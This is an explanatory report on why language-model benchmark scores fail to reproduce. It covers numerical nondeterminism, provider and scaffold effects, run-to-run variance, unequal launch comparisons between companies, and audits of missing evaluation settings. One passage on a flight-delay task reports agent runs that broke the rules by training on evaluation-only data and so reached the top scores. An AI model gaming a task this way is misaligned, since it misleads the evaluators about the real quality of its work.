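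| Model | AIME 2024 score (%) | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | +0.2 ± 2.4 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | +1.0 ± 2.1 | +2.4 ± 2.6 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | +2.6 ± 2.9 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | +3.3 ± 2.4 | +1.7 ± 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | +6.0 ± 2.3 | +1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | +7.6 ± 2.0 | +4.7 ± 2.0 |
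| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | +8.3 ± 2.6 | +8.0 ± 2.1 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but when Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the three Open-RS models, they found no significant gain for any of them. They conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the six benchmarks they used.

One of their arguments is too strong. They point out that the trained models' average scores fall within the range of single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Judged by the standard errors above, FastCuRL improved on both AIME tests and STILL-3 improved on the 2024 test. Their stricter verdict is easier to defend as a claim about general mathematical ability, because each year's test has only 30 problems, which adds a lot of uncertainty that these standard errors leave out.

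Reinforcement learning did better when it started from base models. Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH-500, against 64.3% for its base model. It gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such patterns as overfitting to the older test. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from written solutions, produced gains that carried over better to the newer test. OpenThinker-7B beat its starting model by 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025.

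At least one gain from supervised fine-tuning also shrank in the rerun. Wen and colleagues reported that their 7B Light-R1 model gained 3.6 points on AIME 2024 over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, but the rerun found a gain of 0.7 points. *A Sober Look* lists this model under reinforcement learning, although Wen and colleagues describe it as trained with supervised fine-tuning and used reinforcement learning only on their 14B model.

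The size of a gain also depends on the metric. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points at pass@1 and by 0.2 points at pass@10. From pass@1 to pass@10, II-Thought went from 2.5 points ahead to 3.6 points behind, while S1.1-7B's lead grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points.

### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

Greedy decoding often doesn't remove all this noise. Because computers round numbers, a rerun often produces different text, even though in theory it should reproduce the original exactly.

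The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used for running language models, keeps only two to three significant digits. FP16 keeps about three, and FP32, which needs twice the memory, keeps about seven.

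A model computes each logit from long sums, which the GPU splits into parts. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason commercial services give varying answers at temperature 0. A service groups requests from many users, so the batch size depends on how busy the service is, which no user can control.

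Researchers disagree somewhat about why outputs vary. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, suggest that parallel parts of the GPU finish in varying order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models, because repeating the same calculation with the same batch gives identical results. An earlier test by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, fits the lab's explanation. Llama-3-8B gave varying outputs through a hosted service but identical ones on the researchers' own GPUs, where they had switched off the time-saving optimizations that services use.

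A tiny rounding difference matters only if two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the model continued from different text.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* when they ran a small model, TinyLlama, in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. The outputs differed for 59 of 100 GSM8K questions. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens had exactly the same logit at the measured step. For questions with identical outputs, the median gap between the top two logits was 5.9.

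### From different words to different scores

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. The responses first differed at token 103, where Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight.

Most scorers would give the same result despite such a difference. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same text in both number formats for only 26.2% of HumanEval problems, but the test outcome was the same for 97.6%. But on GSM8K, the answers to 19% of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes can largely cancel out in the score. If 10% of the answers become wrong and 9% become right, the score falls by one point.

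Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each at temperature 0 on eight multiple-choice tasks, and the scores of the best and worst runs differed by up to 15 points. In one test, GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions with five examples in the prompt. It didn't produce the same text in all ten runs for any question, and it chose the same answer every time for only half of them.

The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. This is the gap between pass@10 and pass^10, and accuracy did not vary that much from run to run.

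Long reasoning makes the problem worse because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score across the 12 configurations, in points.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
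| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models. The standard deviation of 9.15 points for the Qwen-based one is about the same as that of the percentage of heads in 30 coin flips. It is also larger than the 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model with sampling, so greedy decoding in BF16 did not make its score more repeatable. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was only about one point.

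Yuan and colleagues argue that low precision also makes sampled scores less reliable, but their evidence for this is weaker. For the same Qwen-based model, averages of 16 sampled runs on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Sampling noise alone would give about 1.6. With 64 runs, the FP32 scores varied more than the BF16 scores.

### Fixes and what they cost

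Several groups have made greedy outputs more repeatable.

| Fix | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding in the same order for every batch size (Thinking Machines Lab) | All 1,000 Feynman answers identical | 42 to 55 seconds for a test load that normally takes 26 |
| FP32 throughout (Yuan and colleagues) | 2.2% of MATH-500 outputs diverged, against over 90% in BF16 | About twice the memory and time |
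| LayerCast: 16-bit storage, FP32 arithmetic (Yuan and colleagues) | Under 3.4% diverged | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
| Recomputing the final logits in FP32 when the top two are close (Du and colleagues) | 22 to 36 points more prompts with identical text on one type of GPU | Under 4% more time |

The last fix takes little extra computation because near-ties are rare, but its benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on Thinking Machines Lab's method. SGLang is a popular program for running models.

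These fixes let another researcher reproduce a greedy score, which is useful for finding bugs and checking claims, but they don't make the score more representative. If "know" and "have" are equally probable, deterministic software will pick the same one every time, but rounding still determines which one, and the final answer may depend on that choice. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many times if the evaluator has enough compute, and using FP32 for a single greedy run.

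### Providers and agent software

Most evaluators send their questions over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model for them, so they don't control the machines it runs on. Epoch AI examined this arrangement in December 2025, alongside its comparison of four harnesses. It reports that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond match independent runs.

Changing the provider had a larger effect than changing the prompt or temperature. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers, four times each, and scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or unfinished answers, or imposed a lower token limit than they advertised. When gpt-oss was run through Amazon Bedrock, the setting for how long it should reason never reached the model, so all three levels performed the same. Provider problems affected newer models more than established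 ones.

Part of the gap comes from how Epoch AI counted errors in this test. It retried failed requests up to three times, then marked the question as wrong. A low score can therefore mean that a provider was overloaded, which matters to a customer but is weak evidence of the model's ability. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing its public benchmark results.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold of prompts and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found a larger effect for Mistral's Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the tasks with their own simple scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it with R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% with the simple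 scaffold and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Switching from the simple scaffold to R2E-Gym therefore reduced Devstral-2's lead from 32 points to half a point.

### Identical runs of an agent

Agents' scores vary from run to run, even with the same model, scaffold and settings. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by running each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an improvement of two or three points based on single runs may be due to chance.

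At temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was still 1.0 to 1.8 points, and in some cases it was higher than with sampling. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Greedy decoding also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score with the simple scaffold, from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's score barely changed.

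*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that an evaluator needs about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and four times as many, 36, to detect a one-point gain. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting the gain and a 5% significance level gives the same numbers.

An average score can look stable while many individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one agent's evaluation five times and got a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point quality index, but 16 of its 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0 and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other.

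A team that wants to use an agent for one job can't rely on an average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this case by having agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent software and model 52 times and scored each resulting program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one.

The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. With three runs per pairing, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. Ranking the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Taking the best of three programs that followed the rules still raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt.

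Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were among these ten, so the rules affected the selection.

### Tracing a difference to its cause

When a rerun fails to match a published score, the mismatch shows that the result depends on something that changed, but seldom shows what. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues report that Open-RS's developers had used lighteval, a 32,768-token limit and 32 attempts per question, so neither a different harness nor a single lucky run is an obvious explanation for the gains lost in the rerun. The rerun changed the hardware and tuned the sampling settings for each model, and the paper doesn't separate these effects.

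Records of individual answers make the search easier. Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared the results with HELM's published records question by question. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs.

The other three involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product descriptions refer to the same item. The old and new runs used the same data, instructions and random seed, and all 1,000 question numbers matched, but every question was different. A newer version of pandas, a library for handling tables, had returned the rows in a different order, so the same random draw selected different products. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by rebuilding the old software environment, which selected the old questions again. Anyone comparing only the average scores would have treated the two sets of questions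 as the same test.

Among the questions that matched between the two runs, the largest difference in results came from a reasoning test with Pythia-6.9B. HELM's records contained empty answers and scores of zero, while the rerun produced text and some correct answers. In the original run, the model began every answer with a line break, which the harness treated as a signal to stop. HELM had sent its questions to an outside provider, Together.ai, while Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves.

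On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed. The instructions called for sampling at temperature 1, so some disagreement is normal. If every question had a 4% chance of success, two independent runs would agree on 0.04² + 0.96² = 92.3% of them. The actual comparison differed from this calculation because HELM's records held one answer per question and the rerun collected five.

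Smaller differences remained on several other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia-6.9B, even though the questions matched and the decoding was not random. Batzner and colleagues suspect that the software that ran the model caused them, but they can't tell from the records whether the cause was instead a different copy of the model, another number format or a change in how the text was split into tokens.

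## Headline comparisons made under unequal rules

A company that announces a model usually prints the model's scores next to a rival's. Both scores can be correct even if they were measured under different rules. The best-known cases came to light because a critic complained or a footnote disclosed the difference. These cases show how large the effect can be and how companies explain it, but not how common the problem is, because nobody can dispute a difference that no company has published.

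### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

*Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, December 2023) announced that Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. Google's product page listed this score alongside 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five solved examples and no voting. Gemini Ultra's came from a new procedure that the technical report *Gemini* (2023) calls uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. The model writes 32 reasoned solutions to each question. If the share of solutions that give the most frequent answer is above a threshold, that answer counts. Otherwise, the model's greedy answer counts. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions.

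The report also contains enough figures to compare the two models under equal or nearly equal rules.

| Rule | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, no vote (GPT-4's score from OpenAI) | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 84.0 | 84.2 | −0.2 |
| Plain vote of 32 | 85.0 | about 87.3 | about −2.3 |
| Vote of 32 with routing | 90.0 | 87.3 | +2.7 |
| The headline comparison | 90.0 | 86.4 | +3.6 |

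Gemini Ultra leads only under the procedure that Google introduced with the model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The greedy scores are a tie, but the other differences are too large to be due to chance.

The claim about human experts depends even more on the procedure. Gemini Ultra's unrounded score of 90.04% is 0.24 points above the human figure, a difference within one standard error. Under every other rule in the table, the model scores at least 4.8 points below the human figure.

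Routing raised Gemini Ultra's score by five points over a plain vote but barely changed GPT-4's. The two procedures differ only on questions where the 32 solutions disagree, so on those questions Gemini Ultra's greedy answer must have been right much more often than its vote. The gain reflects a real property of the model, but customers could not use the procedure. In *Gemini 1.0*, the blogger Zvi wrote that he would like the option to turn it on in Google's chatbot.

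Google disclosed the difference. Its product page has a note that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques", and Pichai and Hassabis explain that the new approach lets Gemini think more carefully about difficult questions. The main results table in *Gemini* includes both the five-example scores and the routed scores for both models. Google could have used the routed scores, 90.0% against 87.3%, as its headline and still claimed the lead.

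The same table makes a second unequal comparison, on GSM8K, and gives no scores for the two models under equal conditions. Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% with a majority vote over 32 answers. GPT-4 scored 92.0% after fine-tuning, with five examples in the prompt and no vote listed. The report's text nevertheless says the earlier best score of 92% used the same prompting technique. Majority voting might have raised GPT-4's score enough to close the 2.4-point gap.

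### Grok 3 and the vote of 64

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam released a week before the announcement. The announcement labels this score "cons@64", which means a majority vote over 64 attempts. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing majority-vote scores with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* collects the figures.

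| Model | Pass@1 | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not reported |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |

Grok 3's voted score is 6.7 points above o3-mini-high's pass@1, but its own pass@1 is 9.3 points below it. xAI's smaller model, Grok 3 mini, is ahead of Grok 3 on single attempts but behind it after voting. Comparing the models equally with voting would require a voted score for o3-mini-high.

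Even the pass@1 comparison has weaknesses. The o3-mini-high score came from MathArena, a public leaderboard, so the harness may also have differed. The exam has only 30 questions, so a nine-point gap is weak evidence about general mathematical ability.

Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that the company was following OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had also mixed the two metrics in one chart, but Data Phoenix points out that it did so for the opposite purpose. xAI used the vote for the model it was promoting, while OpenAI compared o3-mini-high's pass@1 with a vote over 64 answers for its older model, o1. The newer model still came out ahead, and the comparison understated its lead.

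Others in the dispute argued that such comparisons are fair only if the computing budgets are also equal. That objection doesn't justify giving only one model 64 attempts, but it is reasonable and applies to pass@1 too, because one model may write a much longer solution than another in its single attempt.

xAI later adopted a rule that is kinder to its competitors. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post about the Grok 4.6 launch in August 2026, quotes a footnote that rivals' scores are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". Competitors held seven of the table's ten best scores. Taking a rival's best published score makes it harder to claim an undeserved lead, although the scores in each row may still come from different harnesses.

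### OpenAI's votes and tools on AIME

OpenAI also changed its own rules between models. Its majority-vote scores on AIME used 64 attempts for o1 and 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it had stopped reporting majority-vote scores and started reporting scores with tools.

The number of votes can greatly affect the result on a single question. If a model gives the right answer in 60% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in the other 40%, a majority vote over 8 attempts, with ties broken at random, is right 71% of the time, and a vote over 64 is right about 95% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, the vote is right 29% of the time with 8 attempts and about 5% with 64. Reducing the number of votes from 64 to 8 can lower or raise a score, depending on the model.

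For o3 and o4-mini, voting made little difference because their pass@1 scores were already close to 100%. OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini with access to Python scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 at pass@1 and 100% with a vote over 8 sampled answers. The figures for o3 were 98.4% and 100%.

Access to Python changes the test more than the vote does. AIME sometimes asks how many numbers satisfy a condition, which a short program can answer by checking them all. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, and repeated the warning in a footnote for GPT-5. The company presents the scores as examples of how well its models use tools, which is legitimate to measure, but readers may remember the percentage and forget the footnote.

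Later figures show how much unequal tool use could distort a comparison. According to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*, Google reported 95.0% on AIME 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro without tools and 100.0% with code execution. OpenAI reported 94.0% for GPT-5.1 and 100.0% for GPT-5.2, both without tools. Gemini 3 Pro would lead GPT-5.1 by six points if only Gemini used tools, but it leads by one point when neither does, which is less than one question on a 30-question exam.

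The range can be much wider on harder benchmarks. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* lists three scores from xAI's launch of Grok 4. The model scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools, while Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses several agents, scored 44.4%. A quoted "Grok 4 score" can therefore differ by up to 19 points depending on the setup.

### 477 tasks instead of 500

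OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and explained in the announcement that the other 23 would not run on its internal infrastructure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

A reader can calculate how much the missing tasks could matter. If a model's score on the 477 tasks is s, its score on all 500 must lie between

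$$\frac{477s}{500} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{477s+23}{500}$$

A score of 70% would fall to 66.8% if the model failed all 23 missing tasks and rise to 71.4% if it solved them all. It would hardly change if those tasks were about as difficult as the rest. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs and expects this to have a negligible effect.

The omission is therefore a minor problem unless the scores are close. A company that scores 75.0% on 477 tasks has no clear lead over one that scores 74.5% on all 500. If the second company publishes its results for each task, readers can leave out the same 23 and compare the two on the remaining 477.

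Other settings in the same announcement may matter as much. OpenAI allowed the models a context of 256,000 tokens, which raised o4-mini's score by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%. On tau-bench, OpenAI found that the simulated customer often made mistakes in the retail tasks. It added a separate bar to its chart for runs with GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the customer, which lets readers see that part of the difference in scores comes from the customer and not the agent.

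### Five trials or ten

Anthropic has switched between averaging GPQA scores over five trials and over ten, including in its reports on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. This is the least serious case, because the number of trials affects only the precision of a pass@1 score.

For a model that scores 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error from random variation between attempts is at most 1.0 point with five trials and 0.7 with ten. An evaluator who sees both the five-trial and ten-trial results before choosing which to publish could still favour a model slightly, but there is no sign that Anthropic did this.

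Anthropic has changed how it runs SWE-bench Verified between Claude releases, which affects what the score measures. For Claude 4, it removed the planning tool that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had and turned off reasoning. It apparently kept this setup through Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic turned reasoning back on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it used the maximum reasoning effort and five trials. The difference between the published scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore reflects both the newer model and the use of reasoning. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run Opus 4.5 with reasoning.

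### Launch comparisons in 2026

Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem, has become one of the main settings that differ between models. Companies give its levels names such as Medium, High and Max. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. Fable ran at Xhigh effort and Carbon at Medium.

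Other figures from Anthropic suggest that Fable would still lead in a fairer comparison, but by less. At High effort, one level lower, Fable scored nearly the same as Claude Opus 5.5 at Max. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in Cognition's table. If that score came from the Max setting, Fable at High would lead Carbon by about four points instead of eight.

Even two models set to "Medium" may not be on equal terms, because each company defines its own effort levels. More effort doesn't always raise the score. Fable's score fell when Anthropic raised the setting from Xhigh to Max. Max cost an average of $44.70 per task, compared with $6.72 at High. Plotting scores against cost per task would give readers a common scale.

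By Franzen's count, one of the two Claude versions leads on 13 of 15 score lines. This tally overstates Anthropic's lead because several lines have no score for Carbon. Two of the lines come from one test, AA-Briefcase. Fable meets more of that test's written requirements than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 wins the head-to-head ranking by 1,800 points to 1,785. Anthropic notes that the laboratories used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test.

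The table below lists the rules behind some comparisons from the past year. A dash marks a detail not reported alongside the score in the coverage, though the full documentation may include it.

| Benchmark | Scores (%) | Metric | Attempts | Effort | Tools | Who supplied the rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code) | Claude Fable 5.2: 49.1; Gemini 4 Carbon: 41.1 | Weighted share of rules satisfied | — | Xhigh; Medium | — | Anthropic's comparison |
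| SWE-bench Verified (code) | Claude Opus 5: 97.0; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 96.4; GPT-5.6 Sol: 96.2 | Accuracy | — | — | Mini-SWE-agent for all | Vals AI, for all three |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.0 | — | — | — | — | OpenAI, for both |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPT-5.2: 100.0; Gemini 3 Pro: 95.0 | — | — | — | None | Google |
| Humanity's Last Exam (question answering) | Claude Fable 5: 53 | — | — | — | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Artificial Analysis |

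The FrontierMath scores come from The Next Web (2026), which reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and the model before it. Comparing two models from the same company avoids the problem of a badly configured rival, but the company can still change the rules between models, as OpenAI did on AIME.

Vals AI, which tests models independently, made the most controlled comparison in the table by running the models with the same simple agent software. The first and third models differ by 0.8 points, or four of the 500 tasks, so the scores show no clear winner. For Meta, the closest equivalent is Cognition's own run of FrontierCode 2.0, which included Muse Wonder.

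The last row shows a newer complication, which is how to score refusals. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions for safety reasons, and an evaluator can pass them to Claude Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top overall when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures or evaluators tested the two models separately. A score that includes Opus 4.8's answers measures the product a customer gets with the fallback switched on, rather than Fable 5 by itself.

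The fallback can also affect agents mid-task. R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5's safeguards sometimes hand a task over to Opus 4.8. R&D World also lists 83.4% for GPT-5.5 using Codex CLI, OpenAI's own agent software. Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 therefore reflects safeguards and agent software as well as the models.

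### Why laboratories use different settings

Laboratories reasonably object that identical settings can be unfair to a model built for a different setup. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese company MiniMax that its model's tau-bench score differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own programming interface and the standard one. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. If every model had to use the standard interface, the scores would partly reflect how well each model works with that interface.

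The argument supports running every model, including competitors' models, at its best settings. But a company knows its own model better and has little reason to search for a competitor's best settings. Google went further in the Gemini report, where it ran GPT-4 through the new voting procedure with a threshold tuned for GPT-4 and published the result. The comparison became unequal only when Google chose which of GPT-4's scores to put on its product page.

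Epoch AI warns that tuning each setup separately risks gradually fitting the setup to the test, which raises the score without improving the model. If a laboratory reports one score with a shared setup and another with its own, readers can see how much the tuning contributes.

Laboratories also have to change their protocols as benchmarks age. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro because it considers SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated, and Vals AI has stopped running the older test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, failing 15 of 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws. Keeping the old protocol would have let readers compare new scores with earlier ones, but the comparison would no longer measure skill well.

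A laboratory that adopts a new protocol can still compare its new model with older ones if it reruns at least one of them under that protocol. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5. R&D World's table uses the updated Opus 4.8 scores from the new system card, with a note that changes to the harness affect comparisons with the earlier figures.

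## What reports disclose and what standards ask for

The launches in the previous section came with footnotes, but public databases don't give even the temperature for most published scores. Three audits from 2026 measured how much information accompanies benchmark results, and several organisations have listed what evaluators should report.

### One database, counted twice

The largest collection of results is Every Eval Ever, a public database by Batzner and colleagues. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, which came in 31 formats, each from a different harness, leaderboard or other source. Contributors convert the results into a shared format with fields for the settings. If they don't know a setting, they leave its field empty instead of filling in a default.

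Batzner and colleagues worked out how often each field was filled in within each format, then averaged over the formats.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Address of the source | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Provider | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |

This average gives a small format as much weight as a large one. Suppose one format has 10 records that all name the provider, and another has 990 that do not. The average over formats would be 50%, but only 1% of the records would name the provider. In the real database, the provider is missing or marked "unknown" in 98% of records.

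Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined this database with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. In June 2026 their collection had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For each combination, they checked whether the record contained two settings needed for a rerun, the temperature and the maximum output length. The temperature was missing in 93.9% of cases, the maximum length in 95.6%, and at least one of the two in 96.5%. For agents they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, and no agent result included the plan or the limits.

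The two audits draw on the same records, so they are not independent. Temperature is present in 23% of one count and 6% of the other. The difference is probably largely because one averages over formats and the other counts combinations.

The two-field check is also lenient, because a result can pass it without reporting a top-p value, the number of attempts, the prompt or the scorer. Anyone rerunning an evaluation from the temperature and output limit alone would have to guess the rest.

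### What an empty field means

An empty field doesn't prove that the evaluator never published the setting, because contributors copied many of the results from leaderboards and papers, and the settings may have been on another page. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a record of GPT-4o's results from Stanford's HELM that lists the HELM version and the provider as "unknown". But Stanford publishes HELM's question-by-question records, which Batzner and colleagues used for their reruns, so at least some of the missing details probably exist at the source.

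The database records whether each result was copied from a document or came directly from a run. Comparing the two groups would show how much information gets lost in copying.

The same problem affects a comparison between developers and outsiders. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection has results from both the model's developer and an independent evaluator. The independent records contain 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' records contain none. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap is worse when developers report their own results. But developers often put their settings in footnotes, as OpenAI and Anthropic did at the launches described earlier, and a person copying a results table can easily miss them. The missing settings matter to people who rely on the database, but they are weak evidence that developers disclose less.

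Some fields are correctly left empty. For example, temperature has no effect when a harness compares the probabilities of the answer options, and users can't set it for models such as gpt-5-mini.

Reuel and colleagues also list 28 fields that should describe a benchmark and its results, of which the median benchmark has only three (10.7%). This figure mostly reflects whether a benchmark has a descriptive card in the collection. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card have 93% of the fields, and those without one have 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card, so the median benchmark lacks one, even if its creators documented it well elsewhere.

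On 11 November 2026, 78% of results on the live site, *Evaluation Cards* from the research coalition EvalEval, were missing at least one setting, down from 96.5% in June. Decoding settings were missing in 76%. The drop doesn't show that evaluators became more open. The collection had grown from 50,461 to 134,652 combinations, and the site now counts the items that apply to each result, which may not be the same check as in June. The site doesn't explain the change.

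### When two organisations report the same result

An independent score can reveal a problem that the settings don't. In June, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. This is less common on popular benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, where 166 of 401 models had results from at least two.

Reuel and colleagues flag two scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a 0 to 100 scale. Of 181 groups of results that they describe as coming from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) diverged. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, for example, the scores range from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis.

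The 51.9% can't be the general rate of disagreement. Only six MMLU-Pro models had divergent scores. If the 181 groups included all 166 MMLU-Pro models with several reporters, at most 21 groups could diverge, namely those six and the 15 groups from other benchmarks. Most of the 166 must therefore be missing from the calculation. The paper also gives a much lower rate of divergence, 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters.

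The formula in the paper's appendix may explain this, because it sorts reporters by their relation to the model (developer, independent party or collaborator) and so counts two independent organisations as one. The number of groups (181) is also almost the same as the number of pairs with scores from both a developer and an outsider (180). The 51.9% may therefore mostly measure how often developers and outsiders disagree. One of the paper's examples doesn't fit this explanation, because it compares two outside evaluators. On the live site, the rate of divergence between parties was 21% in November.

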